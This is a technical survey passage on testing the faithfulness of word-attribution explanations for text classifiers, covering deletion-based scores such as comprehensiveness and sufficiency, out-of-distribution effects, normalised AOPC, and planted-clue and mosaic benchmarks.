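When attribution methods highlight different words, one way to choose between them is to delete the words each one highlights and run the classifier again. If a classifier labeled a message abusive because of an insult, deleting the insult should lower its score for that label. This doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which words ought to matter, so it meets the condition that Jacovi and Goldberg set for tests of faithfulness, and it has become the standard test. But there are several ways to run it, and they can give opposite results. A classifier may also respond to a text with missing words in ways that have little to do with how it processed the original.

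### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two best-known versions come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Both versions start from a rationale r, the words that an explanation singles out in a text x, and from m(x), the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

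sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the words behind a prediction should make the model less confident. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough for the same prediction. Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score means that the rationale suffices better. Either score is negative if the model becomes more confident.

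An attribution method only scores tokens, so whoever runs the test has to decide how many of the top-scoring ones to delete. DeYoung and colleagues offer two options. One is to delete as many tokens as people marked on average in the dataset. The other is to repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Averaging avoids a single arbitrary cut-off, but the percentages make little sense for short texts. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI average 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% both come to less than one token.

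LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, ahead of gradients, attention weights and random scores. On e-SNLI it scored 0.44, compared with 0.08 for random scores. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention weights and random scores both had a sufficiency of 0.122, and gradients did slightly worse at 0.136. DeYoung and colleagues describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question and offer their two scores as a starting point.

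### A review that splits the two scores

Suppose a classifier gives the review "truly awful, terrible" a 0.9 probability of being negative. Deleting just one adjective leaves the probability at 0.9, while deleting both lowers it to 0.5. Without "truly", the probability is 0.8 whether one or both adjectives remain.

| Rationale | Words left after deleting it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
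| "truly" | "awful, terrible" | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "awful" | "truly terrible" | 0 | 0.1 |
| "truly awful" | "terrible" | 0.1 | 0 |
| "awful, terrible" | "truly" | 0.4 | 0.1 |

"Truly" has better comprehensiveness than "awful" (0.1 against 0), but "awful" has better sufficiency (0.1 against 0.4, where lower is better). Likewise, among the two-word rationales, the pair of adjectives has the best comprehensiveness, but "truly awful" has the best sufficiency.

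This happens because the adjectives are redundant. Deleting "awful" changes nothing because "terrible" is still there, whereas no other word replaces "truly". Comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction depends on the rationale, and sufficiency measures whether the rationale can support the prediction by itself. When evidence is redundant, a rationale can support the prediction by itself even though the prediction doesn't depend on it.

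The choice of score can therefore decide which attribution method looks more faithful. A single word's comprehensiveness is its occlusion score, so no method can beat occlusion on a one-word comprehensiveness test. In this example, occlusion gives "truly" 0.1 and both adjectives 0. If the empty text also gets 0.5, the Shapley values are about 0.07 for "truly" and 0.17 for each adjective, so the top word is an adjective. Occlusion then does better than Shapley values on one-word comprehensiveness but worse on one-word sufficiency.

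### Reducing a question to "did"

Unlike the model in the invented example, real models often don't behave sensibly on every fragment. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure they call input reduction. They repeatedly removed one of the least important words from an input, measuring importance by the dot product of gradient and embedding, and stopped when any further removal would change the prediction. They explored several removal orders at once to find the shortest possible remainder.

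They applied this to three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering questions about a picture (VQA). They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI. The shortest versions that kept the prediction averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 on SNLI.

One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction shortened the question to "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. As a rationale, "did" would have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of 0.

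Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers the original and reduced versions of 200 examples per task. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell from 81 to 32. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. When workers had to choose between the reduced SQuAD question and one with words removed at random, they picked the reduced one only 54% of the time.

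A faithful explanation of a strange model should look strange, so the fact that people find "did" meaningless is not evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Feng and colleagues make this point about the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", which came with a paragraph about two teams. "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model stayed about 90% confident. An occlusion heat map would not highlight "Broncos", and they attribute this to the model rather than the heat map.

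The result is more damaging for sufficiency tests, in which high confidence on a fragment counts as evidence that the model based its original prediction on that fragment. These models were also confident on inputs that supported no answer, probably because they had not been trained to be unsure about such inputs. Deleting words also changed the importance scores of the words that remained. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single unimportant word was removed. A test that deletes words in their original order of importance therefore relies on scores that may no longer hold after the first few deletions.

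The three models were older than transformers. However, Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, and SNLI inputs reduced for one model produced the same prediction in a different model 81% of the time.

### Why unfamiliar inputs matter

A review with half its words missing is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the model's training data. The common complaint is that nobody can tell whether the model's confidence fell because the deleted words mattered or because the input looked odd. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this unconvincing when the aim is to explain one particular model, because only the change in words could have changed its prediction. Training on such inputs might have led to a different reaction, but it would also have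 produced a different model from the one being explained.

Their own argument starts from what people expect of an explanation. Someone who reads that "awful" was important assumes that the model learned from its data to treat "awful" as evidence. The random numbers used to start training and the settings the developer chose should not influence the explanation. The data mostly determine the model's output on familiar inputs but give little guidance on unfamiliar ones, where the random start and the settings have more influence. An importance score is the difference between two outputs. If one of them comes from an unfamiliar input, part of the score reflects the random start and the settings, and readers will mistake that part for something the model learned.

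Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the user replaces the word with BERT's special mask token and measures how much the prediction changes. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. As an invented example, suppose two training runs produce models that both give "awful" a 0.9 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask token 0.4 and the other gives it 0.7. The importance of "awful" is then 0.5 for the first model and 0.2 for the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

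The argument applies to both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because they subtract the same kind of output. Sufficiency is probably more vulnerable to it. In the versions that Hase and colleagues use, sufficiency keeps 5% to 50% of the tokens, while comprehensiveness keeps 50% to 95%, so the inputs for comprehensiveness stay closer to ordinary text.

### Training models to expect missing words

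Training a model on texts with missing words can make such texts less unfamiliar to it. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, made the models much more robust to deletions, and drastically changed the explanation scores. Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing a word. Some produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but none helped as much as the extra training.

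Feng and colleagues had tried a different fix, training the model to be as unsure as possible on reduced inputs. Accuracy hardly changed, and the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Hase and colleagues' approach seems better for testing explanations. A model trained on thousands of fragments with their real labels can learn that "awful" alone usually means a negative review and that "did" alone means nothing. Feng and colleagues' method doesn't teach the model how much evidence each fragment contains, because it trains the model to be unsure on fragments chosen for its earlier confidence in them.

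*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds masking to RoBERTa's fine-tuning and finds no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. A statistical test confirms that masked inputs are in-distribution for the fine-tuned model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked tokens, with anything from none to all of the text masked, so a text with missing tokens is an ordinary input for it.

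All of these repairs produce a new model, so they can help a developer who hasn't trained the classifier yet and is willing to train it differently, but not an auditor who has to explain the decisions of a classifier already in use. Removing the highlighted features and retraining from scratch, which researchers have tried mainly on images, has the same drawback.

Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the rationales with the best scores. They gave the same computing budget to every method, including LIME, integrated gradients and random search, which tries random rationales and keeps the best one. Only their own search method, which improves several candidate rationales in parallel, consistently beat random search. It beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on comprehensiveness. However, searching for a good score can return meaningless fragments.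 Input reduction also searches for short fragments that keep the prediction, and it ended with the single word "did". The search therefore makes sense only on a model that has learned to handle fragments.

### Telling real explanations from random ones

The tests can disagree about which explanation is best, which weakens the more practical defence that they work well enough. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins with a clear example. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation ranked last of four on sufficiency but first on a test that counts how many top words one must delete before the predicted label changes. Occlusion's explanation ranked first on sufficiency and last on the other test.

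To find out which tests to trust, researchers paired real explanations with random ones and counted how often each test gave the real one the better score. The real explanations came from LIME, occlusion, gradients and integrated gradients. The models were BERT and a small convolutional network (CNN), and the datasets were two sets of film reviews and one of news. Each combination of model and dataset had 8,000 pairs.

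| Test | BERT | CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Does confidence rise as ever more important words return? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Do higher-scoring words cause larger drops when deleted singly? | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of top words to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does deleting the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

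Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages and take little compute. The 8% in the last row exaggerates how badly that test does, because the test has only two possible results. Most pairs therefore tie, and a tie counts as a failure.

For the other tests, a coin toss would score about 50%. Comprehensiveness therefore contains real information about the explanations, which would be impossible if reactions to unfamiliar inputs were pure noise. But for BERT it still rated a random list at least as highly as a real explanation in almost a quarter of the pairs. Some of those ratings may not be mistakes, since a real method can produce an explanation no better than a random one, and Chan and colleagues had to assume that this is rare. LIME and occlusion also compute their scores by deleting words, which gives them an advantage on any test that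 does the same. Finally, a test could rate real explanations above random ones every time and still be useless for choosing between two good methods.

### Scores that depend on the model

Deletion scores have another problem when researchers use them to compare models, for example to show that a new training method makes a classifier easier to explain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Normalized AOPC* with two linear models, each with four inputs equal to 1. The first model has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1. Because every input is 1, each contributes exactly its weight, so the correct explanation is known.

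Deleting the first model's inputs one by one in the correct order lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher on comprehensiveness because its model relies mostly on one input. Interactions between inputs also affect the score. In the paper's example, the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.6 if the model needs only one input of each pair to be present, as with the two adjectives above, and 0.925 if it needs both.

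In trained classifiers the gaps are just as large. On the same dataset, the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would thus be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare such scores across models, and they propose rescaling them:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

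After rescaling, both linear models get a comprehensiveness of 1. Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order of deletion, and twelve words already have about 479 million orders. For longer texts, the method uses a search that keeps only the most promising orders. Rescaling can change which model appears to have more faithful explanations.

The adjustment can't change which of two explanations scores higher for a single text and model, because it is the same for both. It therefore doesn't settle the conflict over "truly awful, terrible". It also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs and may make it worse, because the search for the highest and lowest scores selects the deletions with the most extreme effects, and some of those will be oddities like "did".

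### Controlling how many words survive

A newer family of tests deletes words at random instead of cutting at a fixed number. Each token survives with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and the test measures how far the model's output moves. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined these tests for models such as Llama, which generate text one token at a time. With D for the shift in the output and D₀ for the shift when every embedding is zero, the two scores are:

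soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D after keeping tokens by score) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D after removing tokens by score / D₀

Unlike in ERASER, high values are good for both.

These tests are flawed because a method can improve its results by giving every token a higher score. Suppose one method gives three tokens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the tokens identically, but the sufficiency test keeps an average of 2.4 tokens for the first method and 0.6 for the second, and the comprehensiveness test removes the same numbers. The first method therefore has an advantage on both tests. A method that gave every token 0.99 would get nearly perfect results on both while providing no information about the text.

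Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For π = 0.5, the first method's scores become about 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31, and the second's become 0.61, 0.51 and 0.38. Both methods now keep 1.5 tokens on average, so the comparison depends on how each distributes its scores. Repeating the test for many values of π gives a curve for each method.

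They tested this correction on Llama and Mistral models, along with their own new attribution method. The new method did well on corrected comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on corrected sufficiency, so the two kinds of test still gave different results. It is doubtful that soft deletion solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, though some researchers recommend it for that purpose. In Huang and Chan's formula, each random draw either keeps a token's embedding or sets it to zero, so the model still receives texts with tokens blanked out.

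### Changing the words instead of deleting them

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, avoid deletion altogether. They make small changes to a text until the classifier changes its label, by swapping words for similar ones, misspelling them, or replacing names, places and numbers. They keep only altered texts on which the classifier is at least 70% confident. Since the label changed, they argue, the model's reasoning must have changed too, and a faithful explanation should show it. The score is a distance between the two explanations:

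adversarial sensitivity = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

Here τ is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that can handle texts with different tokens. Identical rankings score 0 and reversed rankings score 1.

LIME and SHAP did well on both adversarial sensitivity and the deletion tests, but other methods ranked differently on the two. On film reviews with BERT, the plain gradient had better comprehensiveness than gradient times input (0.36 against 0.22) and better sufficiency (0.09 against 0.27). On adversarial sensitivity, the plain gradient scored 0.04 to 0.18 across the three kinds of attack, while gradient times input scored 0.66 to 0.86.

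Manna and Sett describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient, because random rankings score about 0.5, well above the plain gradient's score. It may not be necessary either. In a linear classifier, replacing one word can change the label while every other word contributes exactly what it did before, so a faithful explanation of the class score should stay almost the same.

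The high scores may also have a simpler cause. Many methods explain whichever class the model predicted. With two classes, a word that counts towards "positive" counts against "negative", so when the predicted label flips, the scores change sign and the ranking reverses. Scores without signs can't reverse this way, and software often reports plain gradients without signs. This would explain why gradients scored low, and why LIME and SHAP scored lower on news stories, which had four classes instead of two.

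### Three choices in every test

None of the repairs has produced a test that the others confirm. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, think researchers should expect this, because faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model but doesn't specify what the explanation should claim. Highlighting a word could mean that the prediction depends on it, that it is enough for the prediction, or that removing it would change the score by a certain amount.

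The last of these claims has its own test, called infidelity:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

I is a change to the input, s is the model's score and φ is the list of attributions. If I removes some words, φ·I is the sum of their attributions, and infidelity is the squared error from using that sum to predict the drop in the score. Lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can all contradict each other. They construct a score for four features and three explanations of it, each the best on a different test. The explanation with an infidelity of zero is the worst on the other two tests. This conflict occurs even though adding a feature never lowers the score in their proof.

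They then describe every test of this kind by three choices: which altered inputs it compares with the original, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines the assessments into one number. "Truly awful, terrible" shows that each choice can matter.

- **Comparisons.** If infidelity removes one word at a time, the occlusion scores have an error of zero and the Shapley values an error of about 0.02. If it removes all three words at once, the Shapley values have an error of zero and the occlusion scores an error of 0.09.
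- **Assessment.** Deleting "truly" lowers the probability by 0.1 and deleting "awful" doesn't lower it at all. A test that records the drop separates the two words, but a test that records whether the label changed does not.
- **Aggregation.** For rationales of one and two words, the occlusion ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.1 and 0.1, and the Shapley ranking has 0 and 0.4. The Shapley ranking wins on the average and the occlusion ranking wins on the worst case.

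Shanklin and colleagues argue that these choices should depend on what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice American lenders must send to applicants they refuse, giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, and if the credit use was recorded wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone can also fail. If either problem were enough to add all 4 points, correcting only one would change nothing and the notice would name neither, just as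 occlusion gives a score of zero to both "awful" and "terrible".

Other researchers judge the tests more harshly. In a 2025 study quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". On this view, the tests disagree because some of them are bad measurements, which should be identified and dropped.

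The invented review supports Shanklin and colleagues. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree on it even though every probability is known exactly, so better measurement can't resolve the disagreement. But several of the problems above would remain even if everyone agreed on what an explanation claims. An importance score shouldn't depend on the random start of training, and a method shouldn't score well on a soft-deletion test by giving every token 0.99. These are faults in the measurement and shouldn't be excused as different specifications of faithfulness. The three-part description also doesn't distinguish good tests from bad ones, since it would fit a test that gives high scores to explanations for highlighting words with no effect. Shanklin and colleagues accept that measurement errors exist, and they leave open whether the choice of what replaces a deleted word belongs to the specification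 or to the measurement.

The right way to test a deletion depends on what the person running the test wants to know. A moderator may want to know whether the classifier would still have blocked a comment without the insult. The right test is then to delete the word and leave no mask token behind, because somebody could post that exact text, and the classifier's reaction to it answers the moderator's question even if the reaction is odd. A researcher who wants to know what the classifier learned about insults can't use that reaction in the same way, because it may owe more to the model's random starting weights than to the training data. For the researcher, the unfamiliar input is a source of error, which can be reduced by training the model on texts with missing words.

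## Planting a known clue and checking whether explanations find it

Deletion tests infer which words mattered from how a classifier's output changes when words are removed. Researchers can also choose the important word in advance. They add a clue to the training data, such as an invented word that appears only in texts labeled "negative", train a classifier on that data, and check whether explanations rank the word first. They call this known answer the ground truth.

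A planted clue is ground truth for an explanation only if the model uses it, so anyone who plants one has to check this. A faithful explanation has to match the model, even if the model learned the wrong thing. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example of a small network whose decisions did not follow the importance scores built into its training data.

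### Nonsense words in film reviews

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) includes this check, with a practical problem in mind. Earlier studies had found that BERT models trained on IMDB reviews largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer would want an explanation to reveal such a shortcut.

They planted three types of clue, using tokens that did not occur in the original data:

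- **Single token.** The token #0 or #1 gives the label.
- **Token in context.** #0 or #1 gives the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** #0 and #1 are both present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The researchers made each example by copying a random text, inserting the clue at random positions and setting the label to match the clue. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token clues, they also inserted only one of the two special tokens into some ordinary texts and left their labels unchanged, so the model had to learn the combination. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, illustrate this with the invented words "zeroa" and "onea". "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the label 0, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label of 1.

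Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM on three datasets: the short sentences of SST2, the much longer IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. On test texts that all contained a clue, every model reached at least 99.7% accuracy. The clue was chosen independently of the text and often pointed to a different label, so a model could only score this high by relying on the clue. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. Learning the clue lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points.

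### Which methods ranked the clue first

The main score is precision, the share of the clue's tokens that appear at the top of the ranking, meaning the top token for a one-token clue and the top two for a two-token clue. A second score, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go on average to find the whole clue. The table gives precision on SST2, where random rankings scored 0.06 to 0.10.

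| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input, summed | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
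| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient clearly performed best. Its precision across the three datasets was at least 0.96 in eight of nine cases and 0.87 in the other. On the LSTM, it typically found only one token of a pair. For ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, both tokens appeared only after going an average of 50 tokens down the ranking.

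Gradient times input showed almost the reverse pattern. On the LSTM it found the single token every time, but its precision for a token in context fell to 0.35 on IMDB. Testing it only on single tokens would not have revealed this problem.

LIME was less precise on average when it dropped words from its copies of the text than when it replaced them with a special token. On BERT, the token for unknown words usually worked better than the mask token. For a token in context on SST2, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because fine-tuning had used the unknown-word token but not the mask. Among the gradient methods, only integrated gradients was affected by whether it explained a logit or a probability. With the mask as its baseline, its precision for single tokens in toxic comments was about 0.7 for logits and 0.3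 for probabilities.

These results come from one trained model per setting and a single run, so small differences between methods mean little. The gap between the norm and the mean on BERT is too large and consistent for this limitation to matter much.

### How one gradient can succeed and fail

The mean ranks suggest that the failures on BERT come from the signs of the scores. The gradient itself can't be the cause, because the norm, the mean and the product with the input all start from it. On SST2, gradient times input put the single-token clue first in 29% of texts, far more often than chance, but the clue's mean rank was 17, compared with 11 for random rankings of the LSTM's inputs. Its average rank in the other 71% of texts must therefore have been about 23, at or near the bottom of such short texts. On IMDB the clue came first in 59% of texts, and its average rank in the rest works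 out at about 257, more than twice the random average of 120.

Gradient times input seems to have given the clue a large score nearly every time, but often with the wrong sign. This error can't occur with the norm, which is never negative.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT cases, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. This is odd because the two methods should differ on a network as nonlinear as BERT. One possible cause is that BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first layer. If the software took gradients before the rescaling, shrinking a vector towards zero would leave the prediction unchanged almost all the way. The correct score for every token would then be close to zero, the reported scores would be mostly rounding error with haphazard signs, and extra steps would multiply them all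 by the same number. This conjecture fits both the matching results and the wrong signs, and would also explain why replacing the zero baseline with the mask token raised precision in seven of the nine cases and lowered it in none.

Users may make such a choice without noticing. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers, multiplies gradients by inputs by default. Summing those products for each token would give the version that did badly here. Bastings and colleagues also blame averaging gradients for another group's results on SST2, where explanations found single-token clues only 12% to 13% of the time. Averaging can't be the whole reason, since the averaged gradients Bastings and colleagues tested found 41%.

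### Joining sentences into mosaics

Planting a clue requires training a new model. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) instead tests explanations of existing models by joining sentences with different labels into one text, called a mosaic. In a mosaic of two positive and two negative sentences, the evidence for "positive" should lie in the positive sentences and the evidence against it in the negative ones.

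Their score is the share of all attribution that falls on the correct side:

TextFocus = (T⁺ + O⁻) / (T⁺ + T⁻ + O⁺ + O⁻)

T⁺ and T⁻ are the total sizes of the positive and negative attributions in sentences of the target class, and O⁺ and O⁻ are the same totals for the other sentences. Each sentence's totals are divided by its length. The score is (T⁺ + O⁻) / (T⁺ + T⁻ + O⁺ + O⁻). Suppose a method explains the class "positive" for a mosaic of two sentences. In the four-token positive sentence, the positive attributions sum to 0.8 and the negative ones to −0.2. In the five-token negative sentence, they sum to 0.1 and −0.9. Dividing by length gives T⁺ = 0.20, T⁻ = 0.05, O⁺ = 0.02 and O⁻ = 0.18, so the score is 0.38/0.45, or about 0.84. Random attributions score about 0.5.

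Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT models for SST-2, IMDB and a set of tweets labelled with six emotions. They used only sentences that the model classified correctly when given alone. Integrated gradients, with the unknown-word token as its baseline, scored 0.92, 0.83 and 0.94 on the three datasets, and LIME scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85. The other four methods, including the averaged gradient and gradient times input, scored around 0.5.

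One of those four was Gradient SHAP, which Sarpong and Commey explain averages integrated gradients over several baselines. With a single baseline, it should approach ordinary integrated gradients, apart from noise the software adds to the input. Integrated gradients did well with every baseline Mariotti and colleagues tried, so Gradient SHAP's score of 0.5 looks more like a bad estimate or a software problem than a flaw in the method itself.

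The mosaic test has a weaker ground truth than the planted clue because a positive review can contain criticism, and Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences distort the score. They found that integrated gradients scored 0.51 on a model with random weights and 0.91 on the trained one, so the score depends on what a model has learned. But they had no equivalent of the 100% and 50% accuracies that show that a model relies on a planted clue. The score is also coarse, because a method gets full credit for highlighting "the" if it is in the right sentence.

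Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) had used a similar test on older networks in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They joined ten sentences and checked whether the top-scoring word came from a document with the predicted label. On restaurant and business reviews, LIMSSE, a version of LIME that runs the model on random snippets of up to six words, succeeded 91% to 94% of the time, against 66% to 70% for random choices. They then had networks predict whether a verb should be singular or plural and checked whether the top word was the verb's subject. LIMSSE succeeded only 62% to 67% of the time, no better than always picking the word just before the verb, while LRP succeeded 86% to 91% of the time. LIMSSE's snippets are long enough to pick out a word like "outstanding" but too short to include both a verb and a subject ten words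 earlier.

### Editing a sentence in a known direction

A third way to get a known answer is to change a sentence so that its sentiment must move in a particular direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, did this for attributions to a language model's internal features rather than to input words. They got the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activations by combining a few of many thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept.

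The study ran SST-2 sentences through GPT-2 Small and recorded 32,768 features from the model's seventh layer at the last token. It trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict sentiment from these features. It then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

The known answers came from two kinds of edit, with 100 sentence pairs for each. One edit deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence. The other added "it was" and a sentiment word to a sentence that had none. GPT-2's probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions.

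The test was whether the features that changed between the two sentences got higher scores than features picked at random. After insertions, a changed feature outscored a random one 79% of the time. After deletions, the figure for SHAP was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and they conclude that attributions detect a feature's presence better than its absence.

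But some of the gap between the insertion and deletion results may be due to the edited word's distance from the final full stop, where the features were recorded. The inserted word always comes right before that full stop, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. The insertion result also provides little evidence about individual explanations, because a single ranking averaged over 2,000 sentences did just as well as SHAP scores computed for each sentence.

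Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed features directly inside GPT-2 and measured the effects on its choice of words. With the nonlinear probe, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of those effects. The signs of their scores did not predict the direction of the effects at all. This is good evidence that agreement between methods does not prove faithfulness. It is weaker evidence against the methods themselves, because they explained the probe rather than GPT-2's choice of words. A perfect explanation of the probe could fail this test if the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

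### From planted clues to ordinary words

A failure on a planted clue is informative because we know that the model uses the clue, that the clue is a word, and that it decides the label. When the rest of the text supports the same label, other words may deserve credit too, but Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the test with clues that always contradicted the text. If a method with particular settings misses such a clue, nobody should rely on it to find similar clues in that kind of model. The method can still work on other models or with other settings, as gradient times input did well on the LSTM, and integrated gradients did far better on mosaics with a different baseline.

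Success with a planted token is harder to generalise from, because the token has no other meaning and outweighs everything else in the text. That makes it about the easiest target a word-level score could have. In an ordinary review, twenty mildly favourable words and a few unfavourable ones may all contribute to the prediction, and a useful explanation has to get the relative sizes and signs of their contributions right. Precision ignores both size and sign. *XAI-Units* (2025), which plants the trigger word "Bumfuzzle" in prompts for a chat model, at least compares the size of the trigger's score with the positive scores of the other words.

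The gradient's L2 norm was nearly perfect at finding clues in BERT, but Mariotti and colleagues mention an L2 version of the gradient among the methods that behaved randomly on mosaics. This was almost inevitable because the norm is never negative. T⁻ and O⁻ are therefore zero, and "awful" in a negative sentence counts as evidence for "positive" just as "wonderful" does in a positive one. A developer can learn from the norm that "zeroa" and "onea" matter, but not which label they favour or that their order decides the label.

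Other researchers describe similar limits. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) rates the planted clue as the most valid of the tests it reviews, but warns that a model may behave very differently on texts without the clue. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* adds that the results depend on the model and dataset, so they can't be carried over to others. *Tracr* (2023), which builds small transformers whose workings are known exactly, recommends treating tests on such models as a minimum requirement. Planted-clue tests should be treated the same way. Bastings and colleagues propose a similarly limited use, in which developers plant the type of clue they suspect in their own kind of model and then choose the method that finds it.

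In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted clues. They found that explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the clue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also point to a clue that the model did not use. Measuring precision on a planted clue can't detect such false alarms, because the model always uses the clue. The models that Bastings and colleagues trained on the original data could serve as a control. They ignore the planted tokens, so a method that also highlights "zeroa" when explaining their predictions is probably reacting to an unusual word.

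## What attention weights and additive word scores leave out

The experiments with planted clues showed how much an explanation can depend on the baseline and the method of combining values. Attention weights require neither choice, because the network computes them while making its prediction, and software can directly colour each word by its weight. Many papers in the 2010s presented attention weights as explanations, and in 2019 two papers disputed whether they are.

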